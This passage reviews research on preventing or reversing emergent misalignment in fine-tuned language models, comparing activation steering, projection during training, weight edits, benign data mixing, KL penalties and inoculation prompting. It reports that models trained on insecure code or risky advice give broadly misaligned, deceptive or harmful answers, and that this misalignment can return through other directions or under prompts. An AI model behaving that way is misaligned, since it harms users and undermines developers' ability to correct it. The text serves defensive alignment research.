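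Misalignment directions also vary with the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from copies of the same model trained on different bad datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned, while ablating its own direction made it less misaligned. Format explains part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code for a Qwen model, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original. A model trained on several kinds of bad data may therefore need several directions removed.

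Later layers can also restore what an edit at one layer removed, and Gulati and Raval's adapter had changed the layers after 20 as well. Jalal-Kamali edited every layer for this reason. Later layers can compensate for damage even without bad training. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 study, found that ablating one layer changed later layers' contributions in ways that offset much of the loss. That experiment removed the output of whole layers, so compensation for a single missing direction may be weaker. Later research, summarised in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), traced part of the compensation to normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a layer, so removing one component makes the others relatively larger.

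Unsteered prompt tokens can also preserve the behaviour. When Herbster and colleagues applied the target method only to the answer, Llama's honesty score under a prompt telling it to deceive was 42 out of 100, and 77 when they also steered the prompt. The model continues to read the prompt's activations while it writes, so if they are left unchanged, the instruction to deceive can still affect the answer.

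### Choosing the strength and the layer

A developer can try to remove the residue by steering harder, but this eventually damages the text. Xu and colleagues suppose this happens because training leaves later layers able to process only a limited range of activations. On this account, a small push changes the model's preferences within that range, while a large one produces activations that the later layers can't process. In their tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference for the target concept at first changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength, then levelled off. The models' ability to give a valid answer was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. The curves were similar when they scaled LoRA and other weight changes up and down, so fine-tuning involves the same trade-off.

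Steering more strongly can even weaken the intended effect. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), trait expression rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove a similar result for a simplified language model. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, until a few tokens dominate. The peak comes at a different strength for each prompt, so any fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

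The same steering coefficient can also have very different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled each push by the typical length of an activation vector, which in a 2B model rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. Something similar may explain the rebound in Gulati and Raval's model, especially if the second layer was really 32, close to the end of the network.

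The best layer differs between models, so a developer can't copy it from a published experiment. Herbster and colleagues got the best results for honesty at layer 26 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. They suggest searching mainly the middle layers with a small set of test questions, because the differences between layers are large. The final test should use new questions.

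## Projecting a direction out while the model trains on unchanged data

Steering a model after bad training usually leaves some misalignment, and benign fine-tuning needs good examples. A developer who controls the training run can instead leave the dataset unchanged and project the unwanted direction out of the activations during training. In one experiment on a 14B model, this prevented all the measured misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the data.

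Developers can have good reasons for leaving flawed data unchanged. A company that fine-tunes models for customers may have no right to alter the data those customers upload. Filtering doesn't help if every example contains the flaw, as in a codebase that always builds database queries unsafely. Sometimes developers can't supply examples of the desired behaviour because nobody foresaw which other topics the training would affect.

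If only the training data is fixed, the developer can change how the model trains on it, or fine-tune the model on benign data afterwards. If no further training is possible, the developer can edit the weights, or alter the activations during generation if the weights are fixed too.

Fine-tuning on benign data afterwards is often the easiest of these options, since about 140 good answers were enough to correct GPT-4o. But it can weaken refusals and may leave conditional misalignment. Projection during training is most attractive when the developer can't add that later stage or can't accept its side effects.

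### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced the method in July 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the team found directions with sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They projected the unwanted directions out during fine-tuning, then tested the model without the projection. When the training data was insecure code, the method reduced misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

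Nadaf points out two drawbacks. The method requires a trial run, because the directions came from comparing the original model with one that was already misaligned. Someone also has to interpret the candidate directions. When the researchers skipped this step and ablated the leading principal components, the misalignment went away, but so did performance on the intended task. According to Nadaf, they also found that adding 100 benign completions to the training data worked equally well, so the method is mainly useful when the data can't change.

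The projection works by changing what training can reward. Let the columns of a matrix Q be unit vectors, at right angles to one another, that span the unwanted subspace. At each chosen layer, the training program replaces the residual-stream vector h with

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient of the loss L, which measures how a small change in each activation would affect the loss. Later layers receive only h′, so the gradient that reaches h is

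∂L/∂h = (I − QQᵀ) ∂L/∂h′

For the single direction v = (0.6, 0.8), a gradient of (1, 2) at h′ becomes (−0.32, 0.24) at h, which has no component along v. Writing more along v at that layer can't improve the model's predictions, so training doesn't reinforce it. When the developer removes the projection after training, the model can again use whatever it wrote along v before the fine-tune, but it should not have learned to write more.

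### A subspace found before any bad training

Nadaf avoided the trial run by finding the subspace in an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, contrasting answers from a reckless writer with answers from a cautious one. The answers covered 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code). Nadaf described the two writers in 12 different ways so that the result would not depend on one phrase, and found a separate four-dimensional subspace for each subject.

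If the four subjects had produced unrelated subspaces, there would have been little hope of a general remedy. Nadaf measured the overlap between two subspaces as

‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / 4

where the columns of U₁ and U₂ are the four unit vectors of each subspace and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.513 across pairs of subjects, while two random subspaces of this size would average 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Writing style accounts for only part of what the subjects share, because the common subspace had an overlap of just 0.182 with one built from contrasts such as formal and casual prose.

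Those measurements pool layers 12 to 35. For the training experiment, Nadaf projected out separate four-dimensional subspaces at layers 18, 24 and 30 while using LoRA to fine-tune the model on risky financial advice. Nadaf removed the projection for all tests.

After ordinary fine-tuning on the financial advice, 27.7% of 2,100 answers across three training runs were misaligned. With the projection, none of 2,100 answers was misaligned. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%, although this is a weak control.

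Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so broken text does not explain the zero misalignment rate. The projected model was at zero at every checkpoint, while the ordinary model had already reached 30.0% a quarter of the way through the data. After a second pass through the data, the projected model's rate was 0.024% (one answer out of 700), compared with 25.3% without the projection, so the projection was not simply delaying the misalignment. On a dataset of extreme-sports advice, the projection reduced misalignment from 25.9% to zero.

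Nadaf also tested whether the projection worked by disturbing the model's normal assistant character. The subspace overlaps with a direction for that character (average cosine 0.565), but when Nadaf removed the overlapping part from the subspace and repeated the experiment, misalignment was still zero.

Both training datasets covered subjects that Nadaf had used to find the subspace. The experiments therefore don't show how well projecting out the subspace would work on bad data about a subject the developer had not thought of. They also cover only one model.

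### What happened to the narrow task

Before running the experiment, Nadaf required the projected model's performance on the narrow task to change by no more than five points. Instead, the share of answers to financial questions that followed the bad training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000.

Nadaf calls this measure confounded because it depends on the same alignment score as the main result. An answer to a financial question counts as following the bad data if it scores below 50, while the usual cut-off for misalignment is 30. The projection raised the average score on general questions from 34 to about 93, and anything that raises alignment that much on all questions will bring both measures down to zero. A model fine-tuned on benign data still performed its narrow task perfectly under the same projection, but this result is no more informative because success on that task also means scoring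 high on alignment.

The model stopped giving reckless financial advice, but the reason is unclear. The projection may have blocked only the bad advice, or it may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf could have distinguished these explanations by asking the model to write in the voice of a reckless adviser, but did not run that test on this model, or any test of general ability. The model may instead have learned very little from the data. The unmodified model's answers score about 95 for alignment, so the projected model behaved much as it would have without any fine-tuning.

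The dataset was a poor test of this question because it contained only bad advice. A developer who has to use a flawed dataset usually wants the model to learn something from it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept much more of the narrow task by using a penalty in place of a projection. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on wrong advice and on vulnerable code, without changing the data. Beforehand, they had selected sparse-autoencoder latents that could both misalign the original model and repair a misaligned one. For each latent that bad training strengthens, they added to the loss a multiple of

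max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the latent's activity in the current model and z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original. If z₀ is 2, a rise to 2.5 adds 0.25 and a fall to 1.5 adds nothing. For latents that bad training weakens, the penalty applies to falls instead.

One setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad data. Performance on the narrow task, reproducing the bad behaviour within its own subject, fell by only 4.14% in relative terms, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. At least in this model, training can evidently teach the narrow behaviour without most of the broad misalignment. The latents all came from a model trained on bad financial advice, so one trial run may be enough to find latents for several datasets.

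The misalignment came back when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, apparently through other features or other layers. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues had a similar problem in July 2025 when they penalised changes along a trait direction, because the model learned the same trait along other directions. Nadaf's projection still worked after a second pass through the data, by which point Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty had failed. It isn't obvious why, since the projection removes only four of 5,120 dimensions at each of three layers and training could in principle use the others. If the projected model learned little from the data, that would explain both why it resisted misalignment and why it lost its narrow task.

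### Insecure code without the misalignment direction

Insecure code is a better test because the misalignment can disappear while the model still writes code. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA while projecting out a single misalignment direction at layers 49 to 53. Like Nadaf, they removed the projection before testing.

| Training run | Ordinary fine-tuning | Misalignment direction projected out | Random direction projected out |
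|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75% | 1.62% | 4.38% |
| 2 | 5.12% | 0.75% | 4.50% |
| 3 | 5.50% | 1.12% | 6.00% |

On average, the projection removed about three quarters of the misalignment. The model still learned the narrow task, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time compared with 10.4% for the random control. Drake and Eberstadt count this as a success because they wanted to show that a model could learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. For a developer, it is only a partial solution, because the model still writes vulnerable code and fixing that would need another method.

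The reduction may be somewhat smaller on new questions, because Drake and Eberstadt estimated the direction from answers to the same eight questions they used for testing. None of those questions mentions code, so the model could also be more misaligned when a prompt contains a coding cue.

Drake and Eberstadt also tried to derive directions from the training text alone, without using any misaligned answers. For example, they ran the unmodified model on bad and good medical advice. None of these directions clearly caused more misalignment than a random one when added to the base model, so a developer can't assume that contrasting the flawed dataset with a clean version will produce a useful direction. Nadaf's contrast between descriptions of the writer seems more promising, but nobody has tested it on insecure code in the 32B model.

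### Why subtraction during training can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and found that subtracting the misalignment direction during training, instead of projecting it out, roughly doubled misalignment. They later found that subtraction also increased misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from an average of 19.2% to 28.4% over three runs. Subtracting random directions of the same length lowered the average to 12.0%, so the increase depends on which direction is subtracted.

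A simple explanation is that subtraction can overshoot zero. Suppose the bad data favours a component of 2 along v, and the developer subtracts 4v from the activations during training. Later layers then receive a component of 2 only if earlier layers write 6. Training pushes the earlier layers towards 6, and the 6 remains once the developer stops subtracting. Under projection, later layers receive 0 whether the earlier layers write 2 or 6, so training doesn't push in either direction. Preventative steering uses the same arithmetic with the sign reversed.

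On this account, subtracting more should do more harm. In one 7B run, misalignment rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at half strength and 51.2% at full strength. But in the only 32B run tested at both strengths, it rose from 22.1% to 33.5% at half strength and 31.3% at full strength. The arithmetic assumes that training can fully make up for the subtraction, which may not be true in a real model.

Drake and Eberstadt put more weight on the type of data. Insecure code contains no mention of its flaws, and they think the misalignment direction is only a shortcut for learning to write it, so a model that can't use the shortcut learns the task another way. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so they think the direction is part of what the model has to learn, and training counteracts attempts to oppose it. They conclude that removing a direction could be counterproductive with openly harmful data.

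Nadaf's results count against that conclusion, because risky financial advice is openly harmful too and projection still prevented the misalignment.

| Experiment | Training data | Type of fine-tuning | Operation during training | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt, 32B | Insecure code | LoRA | Projection | 4.75% → 1.62% |
| Nadaf, 14B | Risky financial advice | LoRA | Projection | 27.7% → 0.0% |
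| Drake and Eberstadt, 7B | Bad medical advice | Full | Subtraction | 24.2% → 49.7% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, 32B | Bad medical advice | Full | Subtraction | 19.2% → 28.4% |

The difference between projection and subtraction could explain all four results, but so could the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which may make it easier to compensate for an intervention. Nadaf argues that the type of fine-tuning can't be the cause, because projection also reduced misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned medical model. However, Drake and Eberstadt applied that projection during generation, when the weights could no longer adapt.

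No one has yet tested projecting the direction out during full fine-tuning on openly harmful data. Until someone does, projection is the safer choice of the two, but a developer who plans to use full fine-tuning should try projection on a short run first. All four experiments used Qwen2.5 models, so other model families would need a trial as well.

### Restricting or editing the weights

Nadaf left the activations unchanged and instead projected the unwanted directions out of the gradient for the matrices that write to the residual stream, to stop the weights from learning to write along them. This filter had no effect on misalignment, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without it. The model still learned the narrow task, scoring 0.819 compared with 0.801 without the filter.

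A little algebra suggests why. A matrix W turns an intermediate vector z into an output Wz, whose component along v is v·Wz. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW and changes the input by Δz, that component changes by

v·WΔz + v·ΔW(z + Δz)

The filter keeps ΔW from writing along v, which removes the second term but not the first. The original weights already write along v for some inputs, and training can make those inputs more common by changing what earlier layers write in other directions. Projecting v out of the activations removes the whole component, including the part that comes from the original weights.

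The comparison is imperfect because Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the stream in the gradient experiments, but used adapters on seven types of matrix in the activation experiments. However, each experiment had its own unfiltered baseline, and the two baselines were close, at 26.7% and 27.7%.

Nadaf had slightly more success with a restriction based on the weights. In three published models misaligned by training on medical, financial and sports advice, fine-tuning had changed the writing matrices along similar directions. Blocking eight of those directions during a new fine-tuning run lowered misalignment only from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a capable bad author on request, while a random restriction of the same size did not.

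Nadaf also made three attempts to edit the weights after training, and none worked. In one, Nadaf tried to isolate the misaligned disposition from the ability to write as a bad character, but the edit damaged the ability more than the disposition. Another subtracted the part of the weight change from fine-tuning that lay in the persona subspace. This part made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment.

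The remaining edit stopped the writing matrices from using the subspace, but adding the subspace to the activations brought misalignment back as easily as in the unedited model. Misalignment also partly returned under a prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected, although Nadaf tested that at only one strength.

Editing finished weights could still work despite these failures. Nadaf measured the probabilities of fixed answers, and all three edits translated the subspace into weights in the same way. The last edit also left almost the whole subspace in place, so it must have missed some of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Complete weight orthogonalisation is equivalent to ablating the direction at every layer during generation, and that ablation has produced much better results.

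### When only generation can change

Projecting Nadaf's subspace out of a model that was already misaligned reduced misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative reduction of about 36% (95% confidence interval 17 to 52%). Projecting out a random subspace made no difference. Removing Nadaf's subspace during training had prevented all the misalignment. Removing it afterwards may have worked less well because the model had already learned to express the same behaviour through other directions.

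Soligo and colleagues had reported a far better result in June 2025. According to Nadaf, they lowered misalignment from 17% to 0.25% by ablating one direction at every layer during generation. Drake and Eberstadt report that the model in that experiment was a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Nadaf also used, so model size and family can't explain the difference.

The number of layers ablated can't be the main reason either. Soligo and colleagues ablated at every layer and Nadaf at only three, but Nadaf's three included layer 24. When Soligo and colleagues ablated the direction at that layer alone, misalignment still fell by about three quarters, to 4%.

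Ablation may have worked better for Soligo and colleagues because they took their direction from a model trained with a rank-1 adapter, and such narrow changes should be easier to undo. Nadaf provides some evidence for this, finding no misaligned answers among 2,800 after projecting the subspace out of a model that had been misaligned with a single steering direction. However, ablating Soligo and colleagues' direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two other fine-tunes, which used different data and training set-ups.

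The most likely explanation is that the directions came from different models. Soligo and colleagues extracted theirs from a misaligned model, while Nadaf's came from the unmodified one. Drake and Eberstadt saw the same pattern in their medical model, where ablating its own direction halved misalignment but ablating a persona vector built in the unmodified model did not reduce it. The best test would be to ablate both kinds of direction in the same model and score the answers in the same way. Until then, the better choice for repairing a finished model is to estimate the direction from that model's own misaligned answers.

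Directions from a sibling model are unreliable. Soligo and colleagues' direction worked across fine-tunes of a single model, but the insecure-code direction that Li and colleagues tested made a medical fine-tune of the same model worse.

In Drake and Eberstadt's medical model, ablating at every layer lowered misalignment to 3.1%, compared with 9.8% when they ablated only the most effective group of layers, but it also made the answers less coherent. These percentages are shares of all answers, including incoherent ones, so part of the extra reduction may come from answers that no longer made sense. A developer should start with a few layers and add more only while the text stays coherent.

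Other interventions during generation have also been only partly successful, including the honesty steering that Herbster and colleagues tried on Llama-3.3-70B. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tried replacing parts of the model's computation instead of removing a direction. They looked in three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for the attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) that most moved the activations towards misalignment. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model during generation.

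| Bad training data | Before replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall in any of the three models. The test used only 144 answers to nine questions for each model, and the medical result was not far from that of the random heads. The method also requires running the original model alongside the misaligned one, so a user might as well use the original, unless the fine-tune taught something worth keeping.

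## Benign data or steering during training: a comparison of preventive measures

Besides projecting a direction out, a developer who controls the training run can protect a model from bad data by mixing in good examples or penalising large changes to the model. Another option is preventative steering, which induces the unwanted behaviour artificially during training so that the weights shift less towards it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares these options for a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. It concludes that adding a few carefully chosen benign examples works best overall. Preventative steering prevented slightly more misalignment, but it often made the model worse at learning the narrow task.

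### How the defences work

The experiments used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four datasets: the insecure code from Betley and colleagues, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 bad examples.

Interleaving spreads harmless examples evenly among the bad ones. Kaczér and colleagues took theirs from WildGuardMix, a collection of mostly synthetic chat data, and usually added 5%, or about 270 examples. They first picked these at random, then tried selecting the ones most likely to counteract misalignment. To do this, they scored each candidate answer by

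s = (L_bad − L₀) / (L₀ + ε)

L₀ is the average loss per token of the answer under the original model, L_bad is the same loss averaged over several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops answers with a very low L₀ from dominating. If L₀ is 1.0 and L_bad is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score means misaligned models predict the answer much worse than the original does, so training on it should push a model away from misalignment. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the models less coherent, so the researchers dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

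The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, discourages the model from drifting away from the original. It adds a term to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ D_KL, where D_KL = Σ p log(p / p₀)

p and p₀ are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models give to each possible next token. Suppose there are only two tokens and fine-tuning raises the probability of one to 0.9. D_KL is 0.37 if that token's original probability was 0.5, and 3.8 if it was 0.01. The penalty is therefore largest for answers that the original model would almost never have given, whether they are harmful or just new. A similar penalty on changes in the activations had almost no effect on misalignment.

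For preventative steering, the researchers computed an "evil" vector from the model's answers under an evil and a helpful system prompt, then added five times this vector to the residual stream during training. Inoculation prompting does something similar with words, in this case the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant." Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) note in *Inoculation Prompting* that it needs no extra data, no new training objective and no access to the model's activations.

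### How much misalignment each defence prevented

Without any defence, 4.0% to 26.3% of the 7B model's answers to general questions were misaligned, depending on the dataset, as were 4.2% to 40.8% of the 32B model's. The table shows how much each defence reduced these rates, averaged over the four datasets. It also shows how well the models still learned the narrow task, measured by how often they gave bad answers within the subject of the training data, relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

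| Defence | Misalignment prevented, 7B | Narrow task kept, 7B | Misalignment prevented, 32B | Narrow task kept, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random examples | 87% | 99% | 82% | 91% |
| 5% selected examples | 94% | 102% | 87% | 91% |
| 5% random prompts, answered by the original model | 85% | 104% | 86% | 95% |
| KL penalty | 92% | 49% | 93% | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 97% | 53% | 98% | 24% |
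| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 93% | 80% | 66% |

(Kaczér and colleagues put the KL penalty at about 95% in their discussion, but their detailed 7B results average 92%.)

Each figure comes from single training runs, so small differences mean little. In the 7B model, selected examples fairly clearly worked better than random ones and also kept the text more coherent. With 20% random examples, a third of the legal model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 13% with selected ones. In the 32B model, selected examples did slightly worse than random ones on the legal and security data. Increasing the share of selected examples to 20% raised the average reduction to 96%.

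Having the original model write the benign answers may be a simpler alternative to selection. In the 32B model, this prevented about as much misalignment as selection did, and at most 4.3% of answers were incoherent, compared with 5 to 11% for selected examples. This fits OpenAI's evidence that training on text unlike a model's own can make it less coherent. Selecting among answers the model wrote itself also seems worth trying.

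The ranking depends on whether the model is meant to learn the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues count learning it as a success, because a company that sells fine-tuning wants its customers' data to have an effect. But a developer who has to use flawed medical data doesn't want the model to give bad medical advice. With selected examples, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to 52% of new medical questions, as many as with no defence. Preventative steering lowered this to 30%, and in the 32B model from 64% to 3%. With interleaving, the model behaves well except on the subject of the bad data, and it can also keep the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after mixing datasets.

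Weaker steering can let a model learn more of the narrow task, but the right strength depends on the training data. At a fifth of the usual strength, steering still prevented 87% of the misalignment from medical data in the 7B model, and the model fully learned to give bad medical advice. With insecure code, the same strength made more than half of the model's general answers incoherent.

### Whether the model can still learn legitimate tasks

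A defence that a company applies to every customer must also let harmless fine-tuning work. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with three tasks. In the first, arithmetic symbols swap meanings, so that 4 + 2 equals 8. The second uses questions in Faroese, a language that rarely appears in training data for chat models. The third trains a 3B model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Swapped symbols | Faroese questions | School mathematics |
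|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 0% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary | 30–38% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| Random examples added | 29–38% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| KL penalty | 0–1% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 32–39% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 34–38% | 43.0% | 91.0% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped symbols. The original model would almost never answer 8 to 4 + 2, so the penalty discourages the answer that the task requires. The penalty didn't hinder learning on the Faroese questions, but Kaczér and colleagues don't establish how often it would interfere with practical tasks.

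With preventative steering, by contrast, the model made no progress in reinforcement learning, even at a fifth of the usual steering strength. In ordinary fine-tuning the correct answers come from the dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce them itself. Steering it towards evil probably meant that it produced few correct answers that could be rewarded. The improvement on Faroese was consistent over five runs, but its cause is unknown.

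Tests on emergent misalignment may also overstate how well the KL penalty works. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that any method that limits generalisation will do well if the goal is to learn a narrow behaviour without its broader effects. Developers usually want useful lessons to generalise. The paper therefore uses nine experiments in which the training data teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the data gives dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim is for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

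The KL penalty did worst overall, even though Riché and colleagues chose the best of three strengths for each experiment. They applied it to unrelated neutral text instead of the training data, so they tested a slightly different defence. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting had better trade-offs on average than concept ablation, the projection method of Casademunt, Juang and colleagues. This is some evidence against preferring projection, although the results varied a lot between experiments and the confidence intervals were wide.

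Riché and colleagues also propose their own defence. They train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns from the mixed data. They then discard the first adapter. This method gave the best average trade-offs and worked even for traits that a prompt can't bring out. Safety-trained models, for example, refuse to write hate speech when an inoculation prompt asks for it, so the prompt doesn't protect them from learning it. However, the developer needs a separate dataset showing the unwanted trait.

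### Adding examples when the customer's data is fixed

A fine-tuning provider can add benign examples without changing the customer's file, because the provider runs the training. Adding 5% more examples increases training compute by about 5%. Selecting the examples requires additional compute once, because the original model and each misaligned model must process every candidate. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with a 7B model takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for 100 customers' fine-tuning runs. The estimate excludes training three misaligned models, which would take about 2.4 GPU-hours at the same rate, but the total is still small.

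The provider doesn't need to know what is wrong with the customer's data. To protect against insecure code, the researchers selected examples using models misaligned by legal, medical and security advice, and these examples still prevented 92% of the misalignment in both Qwen models.

Customers of a fine-tuning service can also add benign examples to their training data. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this through OpenAI's service by training GPT-4.1 on unpopular opinions about art, a dataset that also causes emergent misalignment. The most effective additions were GPT-4.1's own answers to questions about itself, which reduced misalignment more than ordinary instruction data or an inoculation prompt did. At the highest share tested, the additions made up one third of the final dataset, so a customer would have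 to add one example for every two in the original, whereas an inoculation prompt requires no extra examples.

Benign data is less reliable when it comes before the bad data than when it comes after. When Tagade and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-32B on correct financial or medical advice, later training on risky financial advice made it more misaligned than the risky advice alone did. When the same correct advice came afterwards, it brought misalignment back to near its original level. The most consistent preparation was training a model to distinguish its own summaries from another model's. This never made misalignment substantially worse.

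If a contract or regulation forbids adding any examples, the developer can still use a KL penalty, steering or projection. Inoculation prompting might not be allowed, since it changes the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues note that KL penalties and preventative steering are not common in production training, so developers have less practical experience with them.

### Why preventative steering can overshoot

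Preventative steering can overshoot like subtraction during training, but in the opposite direction. If the bad data favours a component of 2 along the evil direction and the developer adds 5, training pushes the weights towards producing a component of −3, which remains when the steering stops. Strong steering could therefore leave the model less inclined towards the trait than it was before training.

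Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) support this account in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and measured the gradient along the evil direction. Ordinary training pushed the activations further towards evil, while steering reversed the push. They then took a model that was already malicious and continued training it on malicious answers. With steering, its evil score (from 0 to 100) ended 61 points lower than without steering. Inoculation prompts lowered it by only 0.7 points. Preventative steering can thus repair a model as well as protect one, even when the only training data available is malicious.

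The reversed push does not fully explain the protection. When Grant and colleagues removed that component of the gradient, steering became less effective but still gave some protection, and inoculation prompting worked as well as before. Inoculation prompts also lowered the training loss by making the bad answers easier to predict, as one would expect if the prompts already account for the behaviour, but steering could raise the loss at strengths that gave protection.

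Either defence can also block something the developer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues trained the model on malicious answers written entirely in capitals, treating the capitals as a harmless skill. At comparable settings, steering lowered the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5 and inoculation prompting lowered it to 31.5, but the model wrote only 51 to 55% of its text in capitals, compared with 99% after ordinary training. Stronger settings almost eliminated the malice but also blocked the capitals.

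The loss was smaller when the useful content was factual. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93% but also made it invent more answers to other questions. Adding a hallucination direction during training kept the rate of invented answers at its original level, and the model still reached 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the direction during generation instead left accuracy at only 37% and lowered MMLU scores. For this task at least, steering during training worked much better than steering afterwards.

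Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on correct medical data, which doesn't teach any unwanted trait. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, as the overshoot account predicts. The effect on MMLU was negligible, and they concluded that steering is unlikely to harm performance on clean data, at least by that measure.

### Side effects on refusals

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether steering changes how three models respond to dangerous requests, which MMLU doesn't measure. They fine-tuned each model on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy while adding the matching direction at a single layer, at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured attack success, meaning how often the model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench.

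| Model | HarmBench attack success, hallucination data | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success had occurred by strength 1.25, when the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the change in refusals.

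Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on true facts, which is probably why they suppressed hallucination much more successfully than Tang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues trained on examples of hallucination, which presumably put more pressure on the model to learn it.

Some of the fall in attack success may just reverse damage from the training data. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after hallucination training but only 8% after sycophancy training, which suggests that the hallucination data weakened refusals. Tang and colleagues didn't measure attack success in the original models, so it's hard to know whether steering restored normal refusals or made the models more cautious than before. They also didn't test whether the steered models refused harmless requests.

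With sycophancy steering, some safety scores improved and others worsened. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench started and ended at 48%, the StrongREJECT score improved from 67% to 61%, and compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

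Each result comes from a single run without a confidence interval. In the benign fine-tuning experiments of Cao and colleagues, changing only the random seed shifted harmful compliance by as much as 26 points. The sycophancy results are all within that range and could be noise, but the hallucination results, at 39 to 85 points, are probably too large to be explained that way. But Tang and colleagues ran no control with random vectors, so another vector of the same size might have had a similar effect. A developer who uses preventative steering should test refusals of both harmful and harmless requests on more than one benchmark.

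### Steering compared with inoculation prompting

Preventative steering may leave less conditional misbehaviour than inoculation prompting. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026) trained models with one defence or the other, then tested them with the inoculation prompt. The steered models usually misbehaved less. In an experiment with a 2B model, steering also suppressed sycophancy better than inoculation prompting did, without reducing the model's mathematical ability.

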